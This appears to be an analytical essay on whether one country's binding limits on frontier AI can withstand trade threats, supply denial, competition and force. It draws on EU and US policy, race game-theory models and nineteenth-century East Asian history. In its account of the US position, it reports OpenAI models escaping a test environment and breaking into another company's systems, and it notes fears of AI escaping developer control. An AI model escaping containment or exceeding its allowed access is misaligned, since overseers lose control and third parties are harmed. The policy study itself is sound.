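# Can one nation's AI restraint survive external economic and military pressure?

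## What national AI restraint is and what it would mean for it to survive

A national AI restraint regime is a set of binding limits that a country places on developing, deploying or using artificial intelligence for the sake of safety. The European Union, which legislates for its members as a single market, has had one since 2024 in its AI Act, and members of the US Congress were drafting others in the second half of 2026. Most of the debate is about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, because such models might help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, or might escape their developers' control. The same models bring in money and add to military power. A country that limits them on its own gives up some of these benefits, and other states may exploit that disadvantage or press it to lift the limits.

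Because restraint must be binding, the definition excludes companies' safety promises and the voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models that President Donald Trump set up by executive order around the start of June 2026 (Roll Call, 2026). A regime is unilateral when the country's rivals have made no matching commitment. Its durability is how long its protective effect lasts, which can be much shorter than the time it remains law.

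### Four kinds of limit

Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, groups slowing, steering and halting AI development together, reasoning that a government needs largely the same monitoring for all three. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that a state that slows down alone risks falling behind, so lasting restraint "of almost any kind" implies mutual verification between states. That may be too broad, because what a country loses to its rivals depends heavily on what it has restricted.

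Rules on particular uses of AI put a country at the smallest disadvantage. The EU, for example, bans social scoring, the practice of rating people by their behaviour and treating them accordingly. The ban leaves European developers with their models, engineers and chips, and a foreign government that permits social scoring gains no significant military or commercial advantage.

Testing a model before release delays its sale, but the developer can usually keep building the next model and learning from that work in the meantime. If the developer must also wait to use the tested model internally, that work slows too, because AI systems now do part of the work of building new ones.

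Limits on speed or scale, such as a cap on the computing power used to train a model, reduce a country's lead more the longer they last. A full pause on frontier development reduces it fastest. Suppose a country is nine months ahead and its rival works at a steady pace. The lead disappears in nine months if the country pauses, and in eighteen if it works at half the rival's speed. A three-month test before each release reduces the lead by three months in total, however many models follow, as long as work on the next model continues during testing. This calculation is rough, because a rival that has been copying the leader may slow down when there is less to copy, but it shows why people who accept testing often reject a pause.

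In other ways, rules on use and release are more exposed than a pause on a country's own laboratories. A pause gives foreign companies nothing to complain about, but rules on use and release usually bind foreign suppliers too, and their governments may retaliate. Use rules are also harder to police, because inspectors can watch a handful of giant data centres far more easily than everyone who has a copy of a model. Barnett notes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, while a few can run the finished model.

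### What restraint is not

Restraint differs from closing an economy. A closed country keeps out foreign goods, people or ideas because they are foreign. Under restraint, a country bans an activity or sets conditions on it, whether the people doing it are foreign or domestic, and can still trade freely in everything else. American models, for example, are sold throughout the EU under EU rules. This difference matters when comparing AI restraint to cases where a great power forced open a closed port. Those powers wanted trade, and a country that only limits AI training may already offer as much trade as other countries want.

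A country shows restraint in the full sense only if it could develop or buy an AI capability and chooses not to. A country with no company able to train a frontier model gives up nothing by banning such training, so even if its ban lasted a long time, that would tell us little about whether other countries' bans would last.

A treaty gives each party a reason to hold back that unilateral restraint lacks, because the others have promised to do the same. One law can both impose unilateral restraint and require the government to seek a treaty. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a US ban on "superintelligence", AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or could destroy humanity, and a pause on advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Their bill would require that department to seek international agreements, but the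 domestic pause would not depend on them. According to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the technology industry, object to pausing without such agreements.

### How a regime can fail

Survival is easiest to define by the ways a restraint can fail. Repeal is the most obvious, though probably not the most common. Dilution narrows a law's scope or weakens its duties, while delay postpones its starting date. Under non-enforcement, the duties remain in force but nobody is penalized for ignoring them. Evasion abroad, or leakage, means that the restricted activity moves to a country that does not restrict it, and its products or dangers may come back across the border. Military defeat ends a restraint from outside, because a state that loses a war, or yields to the threat of one, keeps only the laws that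 the stronger side tolerates.

When a technology changes within months, delaying a rule can do nearly as much harm as repealing it. A recent example is the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The strictest part of the AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, which perform critical functions in fields such as health care, employment and policing. These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed them by sixteen months for stand-alone systems and until August 2028 for AI embedded in products. It also exempted machinery from the direct application of the Act, which looks like dilution, although the European Commission may write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules. Other provisions became stricter. The Omnibus banned AI that generates sexual images of real people without their consent,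 and it shortened the grace period for companies to put in place transparency measures for AI-generated content from six months to three.

The delay should count as a failure to survive only if outside pressure caused it, since a country may also revise a rule because the rule was clumsy. The test is whether the country would have made the same revision without competition or threats from other states, which nobody can observe directly. The official account of the Omnibus, in the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*, a press release of 29 June 2026, starts with a request from EU leaders in October 2024 to act on two reports about the single market and European competitiveness. A declaration the following month called for a "simplification revolution", and the Commission went on to propose ten packages of amendments, on subjects from chemicals to farming. This campaign began before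 Trump returned to office and reached well beyond technology, so it cannot have started as a concession to his administration's trade threats against EU digital rules. Those threats may still have affected the contents of the AI package, which the Commission proposed only in November 2025.

Competition is harder to rule out. ComplexDiscovery reported that Arba Kokalari, one of the two members who steered the law through the European Parliament, presented it as a way to keep technology companies building and staying in Europe. That would make the delay partly a response to other countries' advantages, even if no foreign government had asked for it. Public explanations alone will not settle such cases, because a government that has yielded to a threat has reason to call the result simplification, and one that wanted to deregulate anyway may blame foreigners. Better evidence includes the timing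 of events, whether a concession matches what a foreign state demanded, and whether rules that faced no foreign opposition were loosened at the same time.

### Four pressures, three kinds of country

Four pressures can bring a regime to one of these ends. *Force* includes war, the threat of war, and the effect of a rival's growing military edge. *Trade threats*, or market-access pressure, are tariffs and similar penalties that a state threatens or imposes to make another change its rules. *Supply denial* is the withholding of chips or access to models from a country that needs them. *Competitive loss* is the loss of income, talent and technical standing to countries with looser rules.

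Competitive loss differs from the other pressures because no one is making a demand. When investment drifts to another country, the government has no one to offer a concession to, whereas it can respond to a tariff threat by bargaining, retaliating or calling the bluff.

Countries face these pressures from unequal positions. A *leading country* has developers at the frontier. Its customers can do it little harm by withholding supplies, but it has a lead to lose, and losing it may in time weaken the country militarily. A *large market* buys most of its frontier AI from abroad and has customers whom foreign suppliers want. It can set conditions on entry, which makes it a target for trade threats. A *dependent country* has little AI industry or market power and relies on others for its technology or defence. Its domestic rules may survive simply because no other country objects to them. If a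 supplier or protector does object, the country has few means of resisting.

### The position in December 2026

The United States is the clearest leading country in AI, mainly because of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. China is behind it, but how far behind is disputed. In September, Trump said the United States led China by "a lot". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* had earlier described Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, as closing the gap.

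The EU is the clearest example of a large market. Nagrath (2026) reports that American chatbots receive more than 95 percent of European chatbot traffic in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, published by a Washington think tank critical of the Act. The Act imposes stricter duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Of twelve developers whose models have probably passed that level, seven are American and one is European.

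The AI Act applies to any provider whose systems reach users in the EU, wherever the provider is based. It bans a few practices, sets heavy requirements for high-risk systems and imposes lighter ones on most others. Developers of general-purpose models must document them, publish summaries of their training data and respect EU copyright law. Fines run up to 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. The Act does not limit how large a model a company may train or how fast it may proceed, so the EU's regime consists of use rules and conditions of sale. The dates below come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, which reflects the Omnibus; in an earlier version, the full roll-out ended in August 2027.

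| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | First bans, including social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules; enforcement of these, the bans and the general-purpose duties |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that generates non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems |
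| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI embedded in regulated products |

In the United States, some of the pressure to limit AI development itself has come from inside the industry. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into another company's systems, employees of the leading laboratories published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Zvi Mowshowitz reprints the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and counts 1,224 signatories a day later, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They warned that AI may soon automate AI research and outrun human control, and that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately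 pace the frontier of automated AI development". They want the option to slow down later, and none of them committed to slowing down now. The letter is evidence that well-placed people believe unilateral restraint would badly hurt whoever attempts it. It does not establish that they are right, and their employers are among those who would lose much from such restraint.

Congress has several proposals and has passed none of them. Besides the Sanders–Casar pause, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three bills that would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models:

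- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, is the least prescriptive and contains no binding federal safety standards. The July version applied to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026).
- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require a licence before a developer could release an advanced model.
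- The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal as well as public use. It is the only one of the three that addresses speed directly. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre could make companies keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", which in effect would let it forbid fully automated AI research.

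According to Targeted News Service, the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor, Maloy, but is still a discussion draft, which its sponsors released on 2 December. Most of its measures would take effect only after eighteen months, and Hashim and colleagues call this delay the bill's biggest problem. In the Senate, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported at the end of September that negotiators might be unable to introduce a joint bill before the November election. Amodei now wants legal speed limits on AI that improves itself, as part of a plan that includes coordination with China, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

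The Trump administration says AI is a race the United States must win. At the United Nations in September 2026, Trump again opposed what he called a "globalist scheme to control" the technology and said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". That month, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described him as still opposed to regulation.

The administration's conduct has been less permissive. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that over the summer Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials, with few published rules, made OpenAI delay the full release of another model and split it into restricted tiers. A White House task force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. The United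 States thus already delays some releases, but no statute requires it to, so a president can drop these limits without Congress.

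## The argument that restraint by one country must give way

The Trump administration's claim that the United States must win an AI race draws on a wider argument: no country can hold back alone, because a rival that presses on will overtake it and then dictate terms. Vice President J. D. Vance has worried that an American pause could leave the country "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", a remark that Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, quote in order to dispute it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for racing in 2024 and called hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful". The argument has four premises:

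1. A country that restrains AI goes without capability that its rivals gain.
2. That capability turns into wealth and military power.
3. Rivals use this power to coerce the country, or its own companies and voters revolt at what restraint costs them.
4. The country has no affordable defence except dropping the restraint.

The conclusion that the restraint ends depends on all four premises, and they don't establish when it would end. A pause meant to last until safety research catches up may need only a few years, in which case it matters little that it would have collapsed within fifty.

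### Selection by competition

The argument predates AI. Kenneth Waltz, an American theorist of international relations, argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that states have no government above them to protect them, so they copy whatever makes their rivals strong. After Prussia defeated Austria in 1866 and France in 1870, the other major continental powers imitated the Prussian general staff. Britain and the United States did not, because, Waltz argued, they were outside the immediate competition.

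Allan Dafoe, a political scientist now at Google DeepMind, applied similar reasoning to technology in "On Technological Determinism" (2015). Scholars who study single inventions tend to see people choosing among designs, while those who study whole centuries see trends that nobody seems to have chosen. Dafoe's explanation, "military–economic adaptationism", leaves room for both. A society can choose which technologies to use, but it needs resources and must be able to defend itself. If another group adopts a technology that brings more wealth or military power, the rest eventually adopt it too or lose their resources to that group. Dafoe told the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2025 that technology makes new things possible, but military–economic competition forces societies to adopt them.

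Most of this happens without a war, because governments foresee that they might lose and change course first. This makes the theory hard to test, since a government that adopts a technology out of fear looks much like one that adopts it out of enthusiasm. It also means a government may drop a restraint it could have kept, if it wrongly believes a rival is about to win.

Selection needs strong competition, a large advantage for the adopters, and enough time. The best statistical evidence on competition is Milner and Solstad's *Technological Change and the International System*, which found that countries adopt new technologies faster when power is spread more widely among states, and that changes in the distribution of power come before changes in adoption. This finding is about the speed of adoption in general, so it doesn't show whether a country can refuse one particular technology. Dafoe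 accepts that military competition has declined a great deal in the modern era. The competition that remains puts less pressure on a country with nuclear weapons or a strong ally.

A country can differ from others for a long time if the advantage it gives up is small. Dafoe cites the historian Thomas Hughes's example of British electricity. Britain kept small local power systems, which suited its tradition of local government, until a wartime crisis made their extra cost too high to bear. Japan did largely without firearms for about two centuries before American warships arrived in 1853. AI changes much faster than guns did, so a refusal might fail sooner, though a safety pause may not need to last nearly as long.

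### How well each premise holds

The loss of capability would matter most if AI began to improve itself, because a small lead could then grow quickly. *Why I Think Pause is Impossible*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, supposes a threshold beyond which followers can no longer keep up and have to capitulate. A country that paused just before a rival crossed it would lose permanently. The law professors Arbel and Tokson argue, however, that AI knowledge leaks too fast for anyone to keep a lead. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model built to reason at length before answering, and kept its methods secret. Competitors learned from the release alone that the approach worked, and four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model. Competitors also train models on a leader's outputs, a practice called distillation. Anthropic has documented more than 16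 million exchanges that three Chinese companies ran through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts for this purpose.

A leader that stops therefore gives its followers less to copy. But fast copying also lets them catch up sooner, and nothing then prevents them from overtaking the leader. Arbel and Tokson concede that leads in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips have lasted for decades, because both technologies depend on factories and unwritten know-how. They expect self-improving AI to run into similar limits in hardware and electricity. Measuring how many months a follower needs to reach a leader that has stopped, and how fast it advances once it gets there, would settle this premise. The premise hardly applies to rules on particular uses, such as the EU's ban on social scoring.

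*Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) supports the link from capability to power. It argues that a general-purpose technology such as electricity favours armed forces that can draw on a strong civilian industry in that technology. If AI is similar, a country that holds back its AI industry will lack engineers and suppliers as well as weapons. But Ding and Dafoe also expect the military effects to be delayed and come largely through the wider economy. This helps a restrained country, because it can stop training larger models and still spread existing ones through its factories and armed forces.

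A country could not safely lag behind if one model could give a rival a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for lasting dominance over all other states. Arbel and Tokson doubt that even very advanced AI could disarm a nuclear power, because many of China's nuclear systems, like American and Russian ones, are not networked. To test whether a lead in AI matters, one could compare the productivity and battlefield performance of countries that have the newest models with those of countries whose models are a year older.

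A richer rival can coerce a country without invading it, by threatening tariffs or cutting off supplies, and Dafoe observes that the fear of losing ground to an adversary is a strong motive for reform at home. But a rival with the power to coerce a country may have no reason to make it lift its restraint. A rival that wants to win an AI race would presumably be glad for its competitor's laboratories to stay shut, though it may well attack rules that bind its own companies. With a domestic pause, it is more likely that a rival makes demands about something else, such as territory or trade, and the country resumes development to be able to refuse.

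Voters may also be more patient than the argument assumes. In February 2026, 63 percent of Americans told the Pew Research Center that AI was advancing too quickly, and 2 percent that it was advancing too slowly, according to *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher. But they had not yet suffered any losses from restraint. Better evidence would be public opinion in a country that had already lost jobs or companies to a less restrained neighbour, and a record of what rivals with an AI lead demanded.

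The premise that nothing else works is the most sweeping, since one adequate alternative would refute it. Its strongest version is that defending against advanced AI requires advanced AI, for instance to find flaws in software before an attacker does. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has gone further and said that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment" between AI and people.

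Two studies from RAND, an American research organisation, recommend resilience rather than a sprint to develop AI. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly matches human abilities across the board, whichever country develops it first. The proposed measures include ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) treats resilience and risk management as part of competing well. But Frelinger and Mueller do not propose slowing AI down, so their plan provides little evidence on whether resilience could replace AI capability in a country that had stopped advancing its AI. To find out, researchers would have to estimate the cost of a defence built on older models, allies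 and nuclear deterrence, and compare it with what the country would gain by lifting its restraint.

### The two-country game

Game theory models the argument as a game in which two countries, A and B, each decide whether to race or hold back without knowing what the other will do. The table ranks the four possible outcomes for A, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), under three views of how dangerous a race is. B's rankings are the same with the roles reversed.

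| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma | Restraint always better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Only A races | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Only A holds back | 1 | 1 | 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, countries A and B each do better by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get a payoff of 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back. The AI race is usually described this way, and Abraham, Kavner and Moon titled their paper *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*.

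Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma. They reason that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a race towards it invites a great-power war, and the winner may lose control of the system or see its own democracy decay. A state that puts survival first would therefore prefer mutual restraint to winning. This is a good argument for an agreement but a poor one for restraint by a single country, because being the only one to hold back is the worst outcome in both dilemmas.

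A unilateral regime depends on the last two rows, because it makes sense for A only if holding back alone is better than a race between both. Suppose that A's restraint lowers the chance of a catastrophe from 15 to 10 percent. Restraint is then worthwhile, roughly, if A thinks the catastrophe is more than twenty times as bad as losing its position. If B would run the same 15 percent risk by itself, A's restraint does not make anyone safer. A leading country whose work others copy may therefore reduce the danger by stopping, while a country with no frontier developers can hardly affect it.

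*Why I Think Pause is Impossible* argues that pausing is a losing strategy however dangerous superintelligence is. It assumes that nobody can estimate the chance that a rival will cheat, and concludes that a state should minimise its greatest possible regret. A state that pauses might end up permanently subordinate to a rival that cheats, whereas a state that cheats and gets caught faces only sanctions or military strikes. A commenter replied that a reckless winner may also lose to the AI it has built. The author conceded that the model assumes a prize worth having, and that the prize would be a lottery if the commenter were right. This weakens the argument more than the author allows, because once AI catastrophe is a possible outcome, a state could also greatly regret causing one by racing, and minimising the greatest regret no longer implies that it should race.

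Some limits belong in the last column of the table. Muhammad Amir, writing in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* (2026), expects states to reject any pause they cannot verify, but not to reject a rule that a human must authorise lethal force. An army whose machines can escalate a conflict without permission endangers itself first, so it benefits from the rule even if its enemy has none. Amir makes the same case for crisis hotlines, although a hotline works only if the other side takes part. Commanders who expect to lose if human authorisation slows their reactions may also disagree with the argument about lethal force.

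### What the race models add

A two-by-two table leaves out how much care a racing country takes. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which every team competes but chooses its own level of safety, *s*, from 0 to 1. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI either works, with probability *s*, or causes a disaster for everyone. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, where *e* is enmity. When *e* is 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for a team as a disaster.

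If none of the *n* teams knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. Here *e* is the enmity between teams, which is 1 when they are fully hostile, and μ is how much skill matters relative to skimping on safety. When μ is 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent with two fully hostile teams and 80 percent with five. Halving the enmity between two teams reduces that chance to zero. The danger also falls as μ rises, because teams then have less to gain from skimping on safety.

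More surprisingly, the risk can rise when teams know more. For two fully hostile teams with μ at 2, the model gives no risk if they know neither team's capability, 33 percent if each knows only its own and 42 percent if each knows both. In that last case, the leader sets its safety level at its lead divided by the enmity. It therefore takes a lot of risk when it is barely ahead, less as its lead grows, and none once the lead is large enough. This suggests that the size of a frontier country's lead limits how cautious it can be.

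In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allowed for luck, so a lead only improves a state's chances of winning. They call a race decisive when a small lead improves those chances a lot, and found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. They also qualified the result about knowledge, because states that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut back on safety to win. Unless the race is highly decisive, the first effect is stronger, so the race is safer when states know each other's strength than when each knows only its own.

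Fear of a rival's hidden progress can end restraint even when the rival has made little progress, as the atomic bomb shows. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Albert Einstein's later remark that he "would have done nothing for the bomb" had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

A trailing country may also choose to hold back. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, the weaker state leaves a risky technology unused until it catches up, if the two sides are only moderately hostile or the weaker one is not very capable. Between bitter enemies, a wide gap between them makes the race more dangerous. By contrast, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region", in which players race even though they expect to end up worse off, because the winner takes nearly everything and waiting is worth little. Sharing the prize would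 eliminate this region if the players could trust the winner to share.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) contains the model closest to a national pause. Two states each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. A racing state that wins causes a catastrophe 15 percent of the time, and a pausing state that wins never does. The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0, where a safe loss is as good as a safe win, to 1, where the winner takes all. Technological uncertainty, σ, covers doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence. The higher it is, the less racing improves a state's chances of winning.

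A state pauses if it thinks a catastrophe costly enough. For a state whose rival keeps racing, the cost must be at least

[0.85*W* / 0.15] × (*e*^(0.15/σ) − 1) × *P* − 1,

where *e* is now the mathematical constant 2.718… and *P* is the state's chance of losing when both make the same choice. The unit is the value of a safe win. Evenly matched states have a *P* of one half, which gives the right-hand column below. A companion formula gives the middle one.

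| Conditions, for evenly matched states | Cost at which a state pauses if its rival pauses | Cost at which it pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty (*W* = 1, σ = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Smaller prize (*W* = 0.7, σ = 0.1) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| More doubt about feasibility (*W* = 1, σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |

A smaller prize or more doubt makes a mutual pause easier to sustain, and doubt has the largest effect on a pause by one side. A lead also makes a state more willing to pause alone. Under the conditions in the top row, a state that is ahead by 0.2, slightly more than the 0.15 boost its rival gets from racing, will pause alone once the cost reaches 1.4, but its rival will join only once the cost reaches 3.6. Roussel and colleagues call the range in between "Subversion", because the leader pauses and the follower tries to overtake it.

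Someone who expects human extinction might consider even a threshold of 8.9 low. But the model's "pause" is closer to slowing down than to stopping, since an evenly matched state that pauses alone still wins the race 18 percent of the time in the top row and 32 percent in the bottom one. Pausing reduces the risk only through those wins, which lower the chance of catastrophe from 15 percent to about 12 and 10 percent, respectively. A state that stopped completely would never win, so in this model stopping alone would not reduce the risk, and no cost of catastrophe would be high enough to justify it. The result therefore supports slow and careful development better than it supports a halt. It might also support a halt if the model included diffusion, since a racing follower might slow down without a leader to copy.

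Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly see the cost as high. They cite opinion polls, the AI safety summit that Britain hosted in 2023 and President Joe Biden's executive order that year, which made developers share safety test results. Trump rescinded the order soon after taking office in 2025, so the trend is less steady among governments than in the polls.

Their model allows only one decision, but a real country can revise its choice. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), which models companies rather than states, lets both sides adjust their speed continuously. In one pattern it examines, the leader races to a chosen distance beyond what safety research can handle, then pauses until either the research or the rival catches up. This pause is unilateral and rational, but it ends once the rival catches up, even if safety research has not.

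### Critics and defenders of the race

People disagree about whether countries are in an AI race. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled "Winning the Race", predicts that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. Arbel and Tokson quote similar views from both parties. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, wants to beat China by innovating rather than by adopting "European style regulations", and Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, has warned that falling behind in AI means falling behind everywhere.

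Gilad Abiri, a law professor in China, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to stay ahead. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) accepts national security as the standard and argues that the sacrifice fails to meet it. The performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9 to 2 percent in thirteen months, despite supporters' expectation of a durable lead. Companies report that clear rules reduce uncertainty, and research on environmental regulation has generally found small effects on competitiveness, which weakens the case that deregulation would speed up innovation. Abiri also thinks deregulation would harm the security its supporters expect it to improve, first by helping foreign propagandists and hackers, then by spreading the means to make biological weapons, and finally by leading states to deploy AI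 they cannot control. When every country gives up oversight to stay ahead, all of them end up less safe, which is why the title echoes mutually assured destruction.

Arbel and Tokson object to the race metaphor because military AI, unlike the space race to the Moon, has no finish line. A country could win for good only by conquering or permanently disabling its rival. They add that talk of a race can bring one about, because each side's investment looks like a threat to the other. If so, some of the pressure on restraint comes from what governments believe and could ease if those beliefs changed. But one government cannot relieve that pressure alone, because a rival convinced it is in a race will keep racing.

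Both articles are more persuasive about testing and reporting rules than about a pause. Environmental rules raise a factory's costs but let it keep producing, whereas a pause would stop a laboratory's training altogether. The narrow gap between American and Chinese models supports arguments both for and against a pause. A nation that abandons oversight to gain a few months gives up a lot for very little, but a nation with a lead that small can't pause for long before others pass it. Defenders of the race rarely say how much of an advantage a country would lose by adopting a given rule. Arbel and Tokson agree that an American lead is worth having, but ask the government to weigh that benefit against safety, as it does with medicines or toxic chemicals.

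## Closed economies opened by force: China, Japan and Korea

In the nineteenth century, foreign navies broke down long-standing limits on trade in China, Japan and Korea. These are the best-known cases of forced opening, the use or threat of military force to make a state admit trade, foreigners or technology it had excluded. They seem to support the premise that stronger rivals will coerce a country that holds back. China's limits included a ban on opium, a dangerous product.

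### China, 1839 to 1860

China restricted foreign trade but was never fully closed. From 1757 the ruling Qing dynasty confined European sea trade to one port, Canton (now Guangzhou), where foreigners had to deal with a licensed group of Chinese merchants called the Cohong. The Qing also banned opium, but British traders brought it from India and sold it through smugglers, and the proceeds helped pay for Chinese tea. In March 1839 an imperial commissioner, Lin Zexu, blockaded the foreign traders in Canton until they gave up more than 20,000 chests of the drug. He then destroyed the opium, and Britain responded by sending a fleet.

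British steamships could tow sailing warships upriver against wind and current, and Chinese forts and junks had no guns to match Britain's. After taking several coastal cities, British forces captured Zhenjiang in July 1842 and cut the Grand Canal, which carried grain to Beijing. The fleet then threatened Nanjing, and the Qing court accepted Britain's terms.

The *Treaty of Nanjing (Nanking), 1842* (USC) opened five ports to British merchants, gave Britain Hong Kong, ended the Cohong's monopoly and promised a "fair and regular" tariff. It also required China to pay 21 million dollars: 12 million for Britain's war costs, 3 million for debts that Cohong merchants owed, and 6 million for the opium Lin had taken.

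Britain and China agreed on the tariff in 1843. The version in The Gazette, the British government's official journal, set a 5 percent duty on unlisted goods. Two further concessions that year did more lasting damage to Chinese sovereignty. British consuls gained the right to try Britons accused of crimes in China. Britain also obtained a most-favoured-nation clause, which entitled it to any privilege China later gave another country. The United States and France signed similar treaties in 1844.

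Britain still wanted more ports, an embassy in Beijing and access to the interior. It went to war again in 1856, this time alongside France, and China conceded most of these demands in 1858. When the court resisted carrying out the terms, British and French troops took Beijing in 1860 and burned the emperor's Summer Palace. The new treaties opened about ten more ports, and a tariff agreement made opium a legal import. China did not regain full control of its tariffs until 1930.

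### Japan, 1853 to 1866

Japan's limits were much stricter. The Tokugawa shogunate, the military government that ruled from 1603, feared that Christian converts and their Portuguese supporters would threaten its power. In the 1630s it forbade Japanese people to travel abroad and expelled the Portuguese. The Dutch were the only Europeans who could still trade, and they had to stay on a small island in Nagasaki harbour. Chinese merchants could also trade at Nagasaki, and a few Japanese domains traded with Korea, the Ryukyu Islands and the Ainu people of the north.

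In July 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy anchored near Edo (now Tokyo), the shogunate's capital, with four warships. Two were steamers, and the squadron's guns fired explosive shells. Perry carried a letter in which President Millard Fillmore asked for trade, coal for American ships and better treatment of shipwrecked sailors. When officials told him to go to Nagasaki, he threatened to land troops and march on Edo. The local governor reported that the coastal defences could not stop him.

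The shogunate accepted the letter, and Perry left, promising to return for an answer. The shogunate's chief councillor, Abe Masahiro, asked the regional lords for advice, which was unprecedented. Of 61 replies, 19 favoured accepting the American demands, 19 opposed them, and most of the rest were vague or suggested temporary concessions. Perry came back in February 1854 with eight ships and 1,600 men. The treaty he obtained that March let American ships take on supplies at the ports of Shimoda and Hakodate and admitted an American consul. It included a most-favoured-nation clause but no general right to trade.

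The consul, Townsend Harris, won that right in July 1858 without a fleet. He warned the shogunate that Britain and France, which had just defeated China again, would soon arrive and demand more. "The World and Japan" Database has the text of the *Treaty of Amity and Commerce*.

This treaty required Japan to open four more ports by 1863 and to let Americans live in Edo and Osaka to trade. American consuls, applying American law, would try Americans accused of offences against Japanese people. An attached schedule fixed Japan's tariffs, at 20 percent for most imports. From July 1872, either government could ask for a revision, but the treaty had no expiry date. The Netherlands, Russia, Britain and France obtained similar treaties within months.

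The terms then got worse. In 1863 the domain of Choshu began firing on foreign ships in the Straits of Shimonoseki, and the next year British, French, Dutch and American warships destroyed its guns. The *Convention between Great Britain, France, The United States, the Netherlands* (UK Parliament), signed that October, made the shogunate pay for the damage and the lost trade. In 1865 the four powers sent another squadron to the Osaka area to press for more concessions, including lower tariffs. This led to the *Tariff Convention* of June 1866 ("The World and Japan" Database), which based duties on 5 percent of the value of imports and exports. *An Empirical Assessment of the Comparative Advantage Gains from Trade* (Bernhofen and Brown, 2005) puts Japan's average tariff rates by that time at 2 to 3.5 percent.

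The shogunate's opponents used its concessions against it and overthrew it in 1868. The new government spent decades trying to undo the treaties. In 1878 the United States agreed to give up the 1866 tariff, but only once the other treaty powers did the same, and Britain refused. Japan regained full control of its tariffs in 1911.

### Korea, and Siam's early concession

Korea traded with China and, through Busan, with the Japanese domain of Tsushima, but refused to trade with Western countries. In 1866 it executed nine French Catholic missionaries, and a French squadron occupied Ganghwa, an island that guards the approach to Seoul. Korean troops drove back a French column, and the squadron withdrew after about a month.

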